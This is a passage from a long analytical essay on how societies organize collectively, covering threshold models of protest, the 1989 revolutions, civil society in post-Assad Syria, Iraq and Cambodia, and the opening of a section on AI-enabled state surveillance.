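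Lohmann considers the survey's data inadequate for the conclusions that Opp's team drew. Respondents were also recalling their motives a year after their side had won, and psychologists have found that people who know an event's outcome tend to misremember what they expected beforehand. Such errors may have distorted the evidence for the book's argument that East Germans took to the streets because they overestimated their chances of success.

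Even so, the crowds were certainly large and the groups certainly had few members. Circles of friends, which Howard later blamed for keeping people out of clubs, were enough to bring people to a demonstration. But the friends needed to know where and when to go, and in Leipzig a church had told them.

### How a crowd grows

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation for this kind of sudden growth. Joining a riot or a strike is safer when many others have joined, so in his model each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. An instigator has a threshold of zero and a very cautious person has a high one. The threshold depends on how much someone wants change and how much he or she stands to lose.

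Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are in the street. Now suppose the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one, so that the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9.

| People already protesting | Willing to protest, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Willing to protest, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
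|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, so the protest stops |
| 2 | 3 | Never reached |
| 3 | 4 | Never reached |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | 10 | Never reached |

In the second group, one person protests and nine watch. A journalist would probably describe the first group as radicals and the second as contented citizens with one troublemaker, though the groups differ only slightly, in how cautious one person is.

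Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people protesting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

The same thing happens with less artificial numbers. Suppose 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the protest stalls at about six people, but if it is 12.5, almost everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has a few more people willing to join early, and they keep the protest growing past the point where it would have stalled.

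Kuran (1989) applied this reasoning to dictatorships in *Sparks and prairie fires*, which appeared a few months before the Berlin Wall opened. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their opinion as long as the opposition looks weak, which he called "preference falsification." A familiar example is the greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble. His customers can't tell from the slogan what he thinks, and he doesn't know what they think either.

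A regime can therefore look unshakeable even when most people privately hate it. Governments took care to keep this hatred hidden. The Czechoslovak state ran opinion polls, but its bulletin of results carried a reminder that researchers were not to show it even to friends and acquaintances.

On this theory a small event can have enormous effects. Suppose that in the second group of ten, one of the two people with a threshold of 2 hears that Soviet troops will stay in their barracks. He becomes slightly less afraid, his threshold drops to 1, and all ten march, though nobody has changed their mind about the government. *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will keep surprising everybody for this reason, including the people who make them.

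The theory explains why rulers, dissidents and foreign experts were all astonished in 1989, but it is hard to test. Nobody can reliably measure hidden preferences while people are still hiding them, and after a revolution researchers can always find a set of thresholds that fits. Granovetter's original article included no empirical test.

The ten-person example probably makes crowds look more fragile than they are, because people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of acting out of turn, by joining too early or holding back. With an average error of about 3 percent, most of the sensitivity to small gaps between thresholds disappeared, because someone would usually join by accident and fill the gap. If everyone is willing to go second but nobody will go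 first, one such accident can set off a mass protest. This becomes more likely as the group gets larger, so a big enough city may not need dissidents to produce a first protester.

But people can only respond to protesters they know about. Granovetter noted that when a crowd is finely balanced, the pattern of who is connected to whom can matter more than what people want. If the person with threshold 1 never hears about the person with threshold 0, the protest never grows beyond one person. Bans on meetings, censorship and fear of informers all keep protests from spreading in this way.

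In East Germany several things repaired it. The St Nicholas Church gave people a fixed place and time to gather, so anyone could walk past on a Monday and see how large the crowd was. West German television, which most East Germans could receive, then reported the crowd's size to everyone else. Organization recruited few of the marchers, but it mattered because it gave bold people a place where cautious ones could see them.

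### Romania's insiders

Nicolae Ceaușescu had left Romania with even fewer independent groups than East Germany and no equivalent of New Forum. The uprising began on 15 December 1989 in the western city of Timișoara, when parishioners gathered around the house of László Tőkés, a Hungarian Reformed pastor, to stop the authorities from evicting him. Other residents joined them, and the protest turned against the regime. Soldiers shot into the crowds, but the protests spread.

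On 21 December Ceaușescu addressed a rally in Bucharest. The authorities had bused in much of the crowd to cheer him, but some of them began to jeer on live state television. In Kuran's terms, millions of people learned at once that others felt as they did. The next day the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. A military tribunal had him and his wife shot on Christmas Day.

No union or opposition party was in a position to take over. Within hours a body called the National Salvation Front announced on television that it was in charge. Its leader, Ion Iliescu, had been a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee until Ceaușescu pushed him aside. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, the uprising was genuine and spontaneous, but second- and third-rank officials, with some retired generals and officers of the Securitate, the secret police,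 had been plotting against Ceaușescu for some time and used it to take power.

It is still disputed how far the plotters had got before December, but their advantages are clearer. They knew one another, knew which generals to telephone, and had run large organizations. About 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu fled, in confused shooting that the Front blamed on terrorists loyal to him.

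In May 1990 the Front won about two thirds of the vote for parliament, and Iliescu won 85 percent for president. Linz and Stepan expected events to take this course after a sudden uprising. When students and others kept occupying a square in Bucharest, Iliescu called for help, and in June miners came to the capital and beat them.

| | Poland | East Germany | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organization before 1989 | A banned union that had once had about ten million members, and a national Church | Small groups, many of them in Protestant churches | Almost none |
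| What forced change | Strikes, then negotiation | Mass emigration and street protest | An uprising, then the army's change of sides |
| Who took charge | Solidarity's leaders | Reform communists, then parties allied with West German ones | Former communist insiders |
| First free election | Solidarity won almost every seat open to competition | The former opposition groups did very badly | The insiders won easily |

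East Germany's dissident groups did poorly in the free election of March 1990. Voters chose the conservative alliance that promised the fastest unification with West Germany, and Bündnis 90, the alliance that included New Forum, won under 3 percent. The groups had given people somewhere to turn in September, but they had not had time to build branches, and many of their leaders wanted to reform East Germany, while most voters wanted unification. West Germany then supplied parties, officials, courts and a great deal of money that East German society could not provide itself. No other country in Eastern Europe had a richer counterpart to unify with, so the East German case shows little about how a society without organizations rebuilds on its own.

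The revolutions in the three countries were also not independent of one another. The Nation points out that the East German protests drew energy from the marches in Hungary that spring and from Solidarity's election victory in June. Seeing a communist government hand over power in Warsaw gave Leipzig residents better grounds for marching. By December, Romanians had seen five other regimes give way. Countries with little organization may have benefited from the organization that Poles had built, so a simple comparison between countries could make prior organization look less important than it was.

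### How long the new democracies lasted

Three countries are too few to settle whether organization affects what comes next. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies*, the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar (2018) studied 112 new democracies in 80 countries over about half a century. Those that followed mass mobilization were more likely to survive than those that came about without it, and the longer the mobilization had lasted, the better their chances. This contradicts an older school of thought, which held that lasting democracies come from bargains among elites, and that mass movements frighten the powerful and provoke a reaction.

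He attributes this to organization. A crowd can gather for three weeks out of anger and friendship, but an unarmed campaign that lasts for years has to raise money, train replacements for arrested leaders, settle internal disputes and keep its members. By the time the regime gives way, the movement has people who can run a ministry, local branches that connect the new government to the public, and enough independent strength to object when that government abuses its power.

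Kadivar traces this process in South Africa, where unions, churches and township associations campaigned against apartheid through the 1980s. Many of their organizers entered parliament and government after the 1994 election. Poland also fits the pattern, since nine years passed between the first strikes and the first non-communist prime minister.

Romania fits it less well. Its uprising lasted a week and insiders took power, but its democracy has survived for more than three decades. Iliescu lost an election in 1996 and left office. The prospect of joining the European Union, which is associated with large gains in democracy in Foa and Ekiert's models, probably helped make up for what Romanian society lacked.

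Long campaigns may also differ from short ones in ways that Kadivar could not fully measure. A movement can survive for ten years only if the regime cannot or will not crush it, and a country with such a regime may already have stronger courts, churches or unions. If so, some of the credit belongs to those institutions rather than to the campaign. His sample also includes only countries that became democracies, so it cannot show how many long campaigns failed. Nearly all of these countries still had working ministries and police forces when power changed hands, unlike Cambodia, Iraq and Syria, which the next section discusses.

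The finding still changes one part of the argument about rebuilding. People do not necessarily need strong organizations at the start, because they can build them while resisting, but they do need a regime that leaves them room to do so for several years. Poland's martial law was harsh, but most activists survived it and many continued their work. Stalin's police in 1937 would have arrested Solidarity's founders, and then everyone who had signed the first membership list.

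### A short period when protest worked

The people who marched in 1989 were also lucky in their timing. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) examined how often mass mobilization led to democracy in different periods between 1900 and 2019. They included campaigns of at least 1,000 people that explicitly demanded more democracy. They counted a transition if the country's score on a standard 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy rose above 0.4 during the campaign or within two years of its end.

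Dahl and colleagues let the effect of mobilization vary from year to year, whereas earlier research had usually estimated one average effect for the whole period. They allowed for national income, population and the age of the regime. For most of the twentieth century, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000, and had faded again by about 2014. Letting the effect of mobilization change over time improved the model far more than letting the effect of any other factor change.

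The pattern does not depend on a few famous cases. The team had to recode more than 20 randomly chosen successes from the peak years as failures before the peak noticeably flattened. The recent decline is a little less certain, since recoding about ten failures after 2010 as successes would remove much of it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose work Dahl and colleagues cite, found a similar fall in the simple success rate of nonviolent campaigns, from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010.

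For most of the twentieth century, leaders who faced mass mobilization were more likely to lose office and, after 1945, to face coup attempts. But before the 1980s, another autocrat usually replaced a fallen leader. Since about 2010, mobilization has not reliably removed even the leader.

Dahl and colleagues then asked whether the movements themselves had changed. Campaigns in the peak years were on average smaller than before, drew on fewer social groups, and less often had coordinated leadership, meaning identifiable people or bodies, such as unions and parties, that played a central part. The share with coordinated leadership rose after 2010, just as protest was becoming less effective. Better organization therefore cannot explain why protest led to democracy so often in the 1980s and 1990s.

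This weakens any simple claim that organized movements win. It is compatible with Kadivar's finding, because he studied how long democracies lasted once they existed, while Dahl and colleagues studied whether they came about. The measure is crude. It records whether a campaign had leaders, but gives little indication of whether those leaders had members who would still turn up a year later. The comparison is also between decades, so organized campaigns might have done better than disorganized ones within every decade without affecting the trend.

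Dahl and colleagues think the ruling elite and the outside world offer the more promising explanation. Protest leads to democracy when powerful insiders decide that reform would serve them better than trying to keep power. In the 1980s Gorbachev weakened party control across the Soviet bloc, and the United States, less worried about communism, stopped shielding some of the dictators it had backed. Insiders could also see that life after dictatorship was bearable. Aleksander Kwaśniewski had been a minister in Poland's last communist governments, and Poles elected him president in 1995. In Albania the communist leader Ramiz Alia called an election in 1991 and won a parliamentary majority against a weak opposition.

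This explanation from Dahl and colleagues fits their results, but they have not tested it directly. They think recent conditions are less favourable, partly because rulers under pressure can now turn to China for money and diplomatic support. Egypt shows what can happen without either favourable conditions or a long campaign. Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011 after eighteen days of protest. His allies in the army abandoned him but kept their own power, and two years later they overthrew his elected successor.

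### The clubs that helped the Nazis

The evidence so far suggests that organized societies are better placed when a regime falls, but Germany between the wars is the main objection to treating organization as a good in itself. The political scientist Sheri Berman argued in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1997) that Germans in the 1920s joined clubs and associations in very large numbers, partly because the national parties had disappointed them. Many of these associations kept to one class or political camp, which deepened the divisions between those groups. The Nazis recruited experienced club activists, who brought their contacts and reputations. Berman thought the party would have found it harder to win over a more atomized Germany so quickly.

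Twenty years later the economists Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth tested this idea in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017). They counted the clubs in 229 German towns and cities, from choirs to animal breeders' societies, and compared the number per resident with how fast people joined the Nazi Party. Where the number of clubs per resident was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15 percent faster. Towns with more party members later gave the Nazis more votes.

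The result could be misleading if something else, such as a nationalist local culture, produced both the clubs and the Nazis. The economists partly addressed this by using differences in association that dated from the nineteenth century, before the party existed, and found a similar effect. The result also matches Allen's finding that the party spread through Northeim's social organizations.

Putnam and others distinguish "bridging" groups, which bring together different kinds of people, from "bonding" groups, which keep similar people together. In the study, both kinds went with faster growth in party membership, as did both military and non-military clubs. This is evidence against the objection that only the wrong sort of clubs helped the party grow.

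Political conditions mattered more than the number of clubs. In German states with more stable governments, people in towns with many clubs did not join the Nazi Party any faster than people in other towns. Where government was weak, the same kinds of clubs helped the party spread. Berman reached a similar conclusion by a different route. She thought associations strengthen democracy only where political institutions can respond to what the associations' members want.

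Germany's clubs made it easier for people to act together, and the Nazis took advantage of that. This evidence is therefore a strong objection to the hope that people will use their organizations well, but a weak objection to the claim that a society needs organizations to restore its public services.

The cases suggest what kind of organization helps. Solidarity's members elected their leaders and could argue with them in public, at least until martial law. The union existed to defend its members against the most powerful body in the country, so its leaders had practice refusing orders as well as making agreements. It brought together shipyard workers, Catholics and secular intellectuals who did not much like one another, and it reached into every region. A typical Weimar singing club also elected its officers, but had little reason to practise disagreement or to resist a confident newcomer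 who offered to take over as secretary. This is an inference from a few cases, since no study has compared organizations on exactly these points.

The German result is more troubling for a country whose state has collapsed, because such a country has no stable government. Its clubs might be badly needed and also easy to take over. A rifle club that can gather sixty members by evening, for example, could either guard a town's flour store or seize it.

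## Who rebuilds when the state collapses and few organizations remain?

The communist governments that fell in 1989 left working ministries and police forces behind, but Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria did not. By the time Assad fled on 8 December 2024, soldiers had thrown away their uniforms and police had abandoned their stations, so the rebels who entered Damascus had to find people to guard the streets. American troops in Baghdad in 2003 and the Vietnamese army in Phnom Penh in 1979 faced a similar problem.

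Syria, Iraq and Cambodia therefore come closer than Eastern Europe to showing how a population rebuilds after a state collapses. The questions to ask about each country are which groups had survived, who took power, how fast associations reappeared and what held them back. Syria is the most useful case because researchers were interviewing activists there within weeks of the collapse.

### Approved charities under the Assads

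The Assad family's regime, which ruled Syria for more than fifty years, tolerated harmless groups, as authoritarian regimes do, but ran the unions itself, as totalitarian ones do. After a strike in March 1980, it arrested union leaders, and the ruling Baath Party appointed their successors, according to Syria in Transition's *Protecting the space*.

Its main legal tool was Law 93 of 1958, which dates from a short-lived union between Syria and Egypt. *From State Control to Safeguarding Independence* (Syrian Initiative for Fundamental Rights, 2026) lists the powers that the law and a 1969 amendment gave officials. They could refuse to register an association, interfere in its management, merge it with another, suspend its decisions and restrict its funding. They could also dissolve a group because they saw "no need" for its services, and the group could not appeal (DW, *How an Assad-era law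 is threatening Syrian civil society*, 2026). The security services had to approve groups too, so registration depended on political approval. Most of these powers resembled those of Soviet registrars in 1928.

In *Syria's Expanding but Fragile Civic Space* (2025), the Syrian researcher Haid Haid calls the result a "two-tier civil society," drawing on interviews with 50 activists, analysts and officials across the country between January and November 2025. Approved charities, religious groups and professional bodies could work as long as they avoided politics, and many helped carry out the regime's social policy. Human rights groups could almost never register, so their members worked informally and risked prison, or left the country.

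The approved charities had staff, premises and experience of giving out aid, all of which a town needs after a collapse. But people had reasons to distrust them. According to the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies' *‘We can’t sit back and wait’*, at least 40 of the 83 organizations active in the government-held part of Aleppo between 2011 and 2021 reportedly had links to the regime. According to Syria in Transition, some charities also helped the regime take away the children of political detainees.

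### Fourteen years beyond the regime's reach

If Assad had fallen in 2010, Syria would have had little besides these charities to rebuild with. But during the uprising of 2011 and the war that followed, activists in areas the regime lost set up local committees to organize protests, and these grew into local councils, volunteer networks, newspapers and aid groups. The founders had little experience and often worked under bombardment, but they learned to run schools, clinics and relief deliveries without a state.

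The armed groups that controlled these areas later restricted them to differing degrees. The Cairo Institute found the most freedom in the north-east, under a Kurdish-led administration, where organizations could do some work on human rights and women's rights. In Idlib, in the north-west, the Islamist armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) allowed humanitarian work but heavily restricted political activity.

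Syrians abroad built a third set of organizations. They worked in safer conditions, with more money and better access to foreign governments. They ran aid across the border and collected evidence for war crimes trials in Europe. Some groups moved between Syria and exile. The founders of the newspaper Enab Baladi first printed it in secret, then went into exile, and have now returned to Damascus, according to New Lines Magazine's *After Surviving the Syrian Civil War, an Underground Newspaper Makes a Triumphant Return*.

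Syria in late 2024 was therefore only partly an atomized society. Millions of people had lived under Assad throughout the war, but millions of others had spent up to fourteen years in places where they could organize, though doing so was dangerous. Any success in rebuilding since then may owe more to the people who had been able to organize.

### Who took over

HTS led the offensive that overthrew Assad, and it was already administering Idlib through its Salvation Government. That government's ministers ran the national ministries from December 2024 until March 2025. On 29 January 2025, military commanders met and made the HTS leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, president. He then appointed a 23-member cabinet. The Cairo Institute counted ten ministers in it who were from HTS or close to it, including those in charge of defence, the interior and foreign affairs. According to one interviewee, the government's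 attitude is that those who liberated the country make the decisions.

Kadivar found that long unarmed campaigns produce people who can run a ministry. HTS's officials had gained similar experience by governing Idlib, but unlike Solidarity's leaders, who had answered to members, they had learned to answer to commanders. HTS's officials also knew one another well, as did the insiders who took over Romania in 1989.

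After Assad fell and the police had gone, residents of many communities formed local councils, family councils and civic committees that provided services, settled disputes and kept order. In *Civic Spaces in Syria's First Year of Transition*, a report for the research programme PeaceRep, Gharibah also finds that communities and civil society organizations at first delivered relief and basic services and brought different communities together to talk. Neither Haid nor Gharibah measures how many towns managed this, and Haid notes that participation often depended on the influence of a person's extended family.

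They also had help from Assad's civil servants, many of whom kept working, and from Gulf states, which later paid government salaries. Few communities had to run a waterworks on their own for long.

### The open months

Associations reappeared quickly. Haid's interviewees remembered the first months as a "golden period," when people held debates and cultural events in cafés, schools and private homes, often without asking permission. In January 2025 more than 200 women met in a Damascus hotel for a conference of the Syrian Women's Political Movement. The organizers had requested permission but received no answer, and they argued about what to do before going ahead.

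The new government ordered every organization to register again, including those that already had licences. But it took the security agencies out of the process, and Haid reports that approval often came within weeks. Human rights groups could now register too. Some of the Cairo Institute's interviewees, however, had waited for months, and new groups received only a six-month licence and could work in no more than three provinces.

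Counts of the new groups differ widely. Haid cites nearly 2,500 registered organizations by June 2025, but the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports more than 650 registrations in the first half of that year. The larger figure may include older organizations that had to register again. Neither number is a good guide to how active the groups are, as with Ukraine's registers.

Still, even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who have lived under a repressive regime need decades before they will organize. Polish registrations also jumped after 1989, but membership measured by surveys stayed flat. No comparable survey exists for Syria, so it is unclear whether ordinary Syrians joined these groups or a few thousand experienced activists founded them.

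### Where the organizers came from

Haid's and the Cairo Institute's accounts suggest that experienced activists did much of the rebuilding in Syria after Assad's fall. Regions he had held tightly, especially the Mediterranean coast, had few organized groups beyond relief charities, and the Cairo Institute found that they faced a bigger crisis than other regions. Organizations from former opposition areas and the north-east had more money, training and experience, and several expanded into places the regime had controlled. Synergy, an association for victims in the north-east, began supporting new local initiatives across the country.

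This comparison between regions is the closest the Syrian evidence comes to a test of atomization. The regions where the regime had allowed the least independent organization had the least to build on when it fell. But the coast is also home to many Alawites, the religious minority to which the Assads belonged. Residents there feared revenge from the start, and fighting in March 2025 killed more than 1,500 people, most of them probably civilians. Fear of travelling would keep people from founding many organizations, whatever their history.

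Damascus is another exception to the simple version of the argument. The regime had held it throughout the war and it had few independent groups of its own, but after the collapse it became the liveliest place in the country. It could revive quickly because activists arrived from other regions and from abroad. The new authorities also tolerated unapproved events because they wanted the capital to look like a success.

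The new government also favoured organizers it knew. People from groups with a history of opposing Assad often got more freedom, while officials viewed those from formerly regime-held areas with suspicion. But an opposition past did not guarantee approval. The director of a Syrian organization based in Europe told Haid that officials had delayed a project for a long time. When staff asked why, an official said the authorities did not know them, although they had worked inside Syria for more than ten years.

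Returning groups could also crowd out local ones. A women's organization in northern Syria told the Cairo Institute that it might close after more than seven years, because the exile groups that used to fund it now planned to do the work themselves. Outside organizers can bring skills a region lacks, but they may also displace local leaders who have just begun to gain experience.

### How the space narrowed

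By March 2025, officials who had once given verbal permission wanted stamped letters, agendas, lists of participants and speakers' CVs. Government supporters attacked some protests, including one in Damascus that month for the victims on the coast. After fighting in the southern province of Sweida killed hundreds of people in July, officials rejected more applications, and many activists moved their meetings into private homes.

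Officials usually welcomed food deliveries and street cleaning but were wary of discussions about the constitution, political reform or justice for past crimes. They gave one organization permission for a project on such themes, then withdrew it a couple of weeks later, when work had only just begun. They said the government was already dealing with these issues and that the organization should focus on something else. Syria's new rulers seemed to want groups to fill gaps in public services without questioning the government, which is close to what the Assads had wanted.

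According to Gharibah, the government also bypassed independent organizations, increasingly consulting individuals or working through religious, sectarian and tribal ties. A tribal elder can be a real leader, but members of the tribe cannot vote him out, and outsiders have no say. This kind of consultation also puts members of groups that mix communities at a greater disadvantage.

Mistrust also spread among the activists. Some groups in Sweida cut ties with organizations elsewhere that had failed to condemn the killings there. Hanady Zahlout, an activist from the coast who lost three brothers in the March massacres, said some organizations never offered condolences. One activist Haid interviewed had faced similar violence under Assad in 2011, but this time felt paralyzed by "a mix of shock and betrayal" and stopped taking part. This resembles the pattern in the studies of informers and camps,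 where harm from trusted people seemed to leave especially lasting distrust.

The old law then came back into use. On 1 October 2025 the Ministry of Social Affairs cited Law 93 when it told organizations to get approval before accepting foreign money or joining international bodies. In STJ's *Joint Position Paper on the Directive from the Minister of Social Affairs* (2025), organizations objected that many of them had worked with considerable freedom in northern Syria or in exile and had only recently begun to return.

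Syrians disagree about whether the government wants to control civil society or lacks the capacity to reform the law. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documented abuses throughout the war, told DW in February 2026 that it had registered, worked freely and could criticize the state. Its head said it had also had trouble registering in France. Amna Guellali of the Cairo Institute accepted that the government lacked capacity, but argued that governments committed to democracy usually reform such laws early. The people most at risk may be the least heard in this debate. An international organization told the Danish Immigration Service, whose findings the EUAA cites, that Sunni Arabs could often criticize the government without consequences, while Druze, Kurds, Alawites and Christians risked accusations of disloyalty.

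The government has been drafting a replacement for Law 93, and the ministry circulated a version in October 2026 (TIMEP, *Syria’s Draft NGO Law*, 2026). The Syrian Initiative for Fundamental Rights wants the new law to let a group gain legal status simply by notifying a civilian office of its name, address and aims, and to allow only a court to dissolve it. On 25 November al-Sharaa repealed all legal provisions that deny people the right to go to court (Hadawe, *President al-Sharaa issues law repealing provisions restricting right to litigation*, 2026). The repeal might help groups challenge decisions made under Law 93, depending on how judges apply it. On 3 December the Foreign Ministry and a parliamentary committee were still discussing the draft, the state news agency reported (Hadawe, *Foreign Ministry, People’s Assembly discuss draft law on local NGOs*, 2026).

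The two large sets of interviews, by Haid and the Cairo Institute, were mostly with people who already belonged to organizations. The Cairo Institute interviewed 30 people and concentrated on human rights groups, which face the most restrictions. The interviews are good evidence of how officials treat activists, but they contain much less about Syrians who never joined anything, the main subject of the argument about atomization.

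### Iraq's mosques and exiles

Saddam Hussein's Baath Party, a rival of the Syrian one, left Iraq with even less independent organization than Assad left Syria. It had crushed the Communist Party, once among the largest in the Arab world, and a 1987 law abolished unions in state enterprises. Kurdish parties had governed their own region in the north since 1991. Elsewhere, mosques were the main exception, because even Saddam could not stop people from gathering to pray. In the 1990s the Shia cleric Mohammad Sadiq al-Sadr built a network of Friday preachers among the poor. The regime tolerated him at first. Gunmen killed him in 1999, and most Iraqis blamed the regime, but much of his network survived.

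When American troops took Baghdad in April 2003, looters stripped ministries and hospitals. Followers of Sadr's son Muqtada guarded hospitals, collected rubbish and handed out food in a poor district of the capital that they renamed Sadr City. They had places to meet, members who knew the streets and leaders whom people believed, all of which the imagined town in the first section needed. They also formed a militia that summer, and some of its members later murdered Sunni civilians.

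Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shia cleric, held no office and had no militia. When the Americans planned to have regional meetings choose an assembly, he demanded elections, and in January 2004 tens of thousands of people marched in support. The Americans dropped the plan, and Iraqis voted a year later.

Parties returning from exile took most of the national offices. The two main Shia Islamist parties had survived abroad, largely in Iran, and one of them came back with its own armed wing. In January 2005 an alliance built around them won 140 of the 275 seats in Iraq's parliament. Every prime minister between 2004 and 2022 had spent years in exile. Secular Iraqis who had stayed in the country could not build parties under Saddam, so they started far behind.

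Associations returned to Iraq within weeks, as they did in Syria. Newspapers multiplied, and oil workers in Basra formed a union and went on strike that August. But the occupation authority kept Saddam's 1987 law, so the union had no legal standing. Iraq did not have a more liberal law on non-governmental organizations until 2010.

In Iraq, violence did more damage than the law. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the army, which left several hundred thousand trained soldiers without jobs. After a bombing destroyed much of a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006, militias drove families out of mixed neighbourhoods. The United Nations counted more than 34,000 civilian deaths that year. Sunni and Shia Iraqis each had groups to turn to, but few groups included both.

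### Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, went further than Stalin or the Kims. It emptied the cities and abolished money, markets and schools. It forced monks out of their monasteries, made villagers eat in communal halls and used children to spy on adults. Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died. By common estimates, fewer than 50 of the country's roughly 500 doctors remained, and about three quarters of its teachers had died or fled.

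No organization comparable to Iraq's mosques or Idlib's government remained inside Cambodia. Vietnam invaded in the last days of 1978 and installed a new administration. Its leading figures included former Khmer Rouge officers who had fled to Vietnam, among them Hun Sen, and Cambodian communists who had lived in Hanoi since the 1950s. Vietnamese advisers worked in the ministries, and Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989.

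Under this administration, some services returned surprisingly fast. Schools reopened in autumn 1979, and nearly a million children soon enrolled. Anyone literate could become a teacher, under the slogan that those who knew more should teach those who knew less. The government also grouped families to share land and oxen, but many villagers gradually returned to farming with relatives during the 1980s. They also rebuilt Buddhist temples, although for most of the decade the state allowed only older men to become monks.

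Independent associations took much longer to appear. The new regime ran its own mass organizations for women, young people and workers, and Cambodian human rights groups appeared only around the 1991 peace agreement, twelve years after the Khmer Rouge fell. The government would not have let Cambodians organize independently before then, so the delay does not prove that they were unwilling to. Hun Sen's party lost the UN-run election in 1993 but forced its way into a coalition, and he remained prime minister until 2023. A 2015 law gives officials broad powers to refuse to register associations, much as Law 93 does in Syria.

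*State Repression, Exit, and Voice*, by the economists Mathias Iwanowsky and Andreas Madestam, examines the lasting damage from Khmer Rouge rule. The regime sent more forced labourers to areas with good harvests, and more people died there. Because harvests depended on rainfall, the economists could use rainfall in those years to compare places that suffered more or less for reasons unconnected to local politics. More than three decades later, people in the worse-hit places were more likely to vote for the opposition, but they trusted others less and took less part in community life. The finding on trust resembles the one from the Soviet camps, but the camps had no such effect on civic groups.

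Anthropologists disagree about how atomized Cambodian villages became. In *When Every Household is an Island* (1996), Jan Ovesen, Ing-Britt Trankell and Joakim Öjendal argued that village ties beyond the family were weak and perhaps always had been. May Ebihara returned to the rice-growing village where she had lived before the war and found that about half the people she had known there had died under the Khmer Rouge. But the survivors were again helping relatives and friends with farm work and ceremonies. If Ovesen and his colleagues are right about earlier times, some of the weakness in village ties that visitors noticed in the 1990s was older than the Khmer Rouge.

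### Who fills the vacuum

| | Syria after 2024 | Iraq after 2003 | Cambodia after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had survived? | Approved charities, plus groups formed in opposition areas and in exile | Mosque networks, Kurdish parties and parties in exile | Families and a few educated people |
| Who took power? | An armed group that had governed Idlib | American officials, then mainly parties back from exile | Vietnam, through Cambodian communists who had fled there |
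| How fast did associations reappear? | Within weeks | Within weeks | After about twelve years, apart from temples |
| What held them back? | Old laws, official suspicion and sectarian killing | Sectarian war and old restrictions on unions | One-party rule, civil war and the loss of educated people |

In all three countries, the people who took power had organized somewhere the old regime could not reach. HTS organized in Idlib, Iraq's Islamist parties mainly in Iran, and Cambodia's new rulers in Vietnam. Iraq was the only one where a rival force of comparable size emerged inside the country, from the mosques. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Romania, where people with existing connections also moved faster than everyone else.

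It is much harder to say how far atomization caused the difficulties that followed. War complicates the comparison most in Syria, where it killed hundreds of thousands of people but also made it possible for independent groups to form. By July 2025, 90 percent of Syrians lived below the poverty line, and poverty that widespread would limit club membership in any country.

Foreign forces mattered most in Iraq and Cambodia, where outsiders decided who governed first. No one knows what Iraqis would have built without an occupation, or Cambodians without Vietnamese advisers. The occupiers also caused some of the disorder, most obviously by disbanding Iraq's army, but Cambodia's schools might not have reopened so soon without foreign help.

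Sectarian division did severe damage in Iraq and Syria, but it cannot explain why associations took far longer to return in Cambodia, where most people were Khmer Buddhists. It is also partly linked to atomization. Saddam and the Assads relied on loyal communities and prevented most organizations that might have joined people across sects, so Iraqis and Syrians who needed protection after the collapse turned to their own sects. Older religious divisions and the violence itself also pushed them to do so, and no study has separated the effects of these causes.

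The cases are better evidence on the stronger claim, that an atomized population could not reorganize at all. Syrians formed councils within days, Iraqi oil workers formed a union under occupation, and Cambodians with a few years of schooling taught children to read. But to rebuild national institutions, people in all three countries depended on territory the old regime had lost, exiles it had driven out or a foreign army. North Korea comes closest to lacking all of these, although more than 30,000 of its people have escaped to the South.

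## What would rule through pervasive AI do to association that informers could not?

The Stasi had roughly one informer for every hundred East Germans, yet friends still met in kitchens and, in 1989, marched together. Rule through pervasive AI might reach those circles of friends too. Devices could record everybody, and police could arrest organizers sooner. A state run largely by machines would depend less on its people, and people who turned to AI for advice and company might need one another less.

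The measurements come mainly from China, whose police bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s, and from surveys of chatbot users, mostly in freer countries. How far these effects would go in a fully automated state is conjecture.

### How large a group can meet safely?

Suppose one person in a hundred informs and informers are spread at random. The chance that a group of n people contains no informer is then 0.99 to the power n. The right-hand column of the table shows the chance that no one in the group carries a recording device, assuming that only half of people do.

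| People in the group | Chance that nobody informs | Chance that no device records the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 | 61 percent | Practically zero |
| 100 | 37 percent | Practically zero |

On these odds ten friends would be fairly safe, while a club of a hundred would probably include an informer.

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) explains that surveillance by informers works only if agents get inside people's close social networks. Stasi officers therefore recruited people whom their targets already trusted, rather than spreading informers at random. An ordinary choir of fifty probably had better odds of being free of informers than the table suggests, and a dissident group of ten had far worse odds. In 1990 East Germans learned that Wolfgang Schnur, who chaired Democratic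 Awakening, and Ibrahim Böhme, who led the new Social Democratic party, had both been informers for years.

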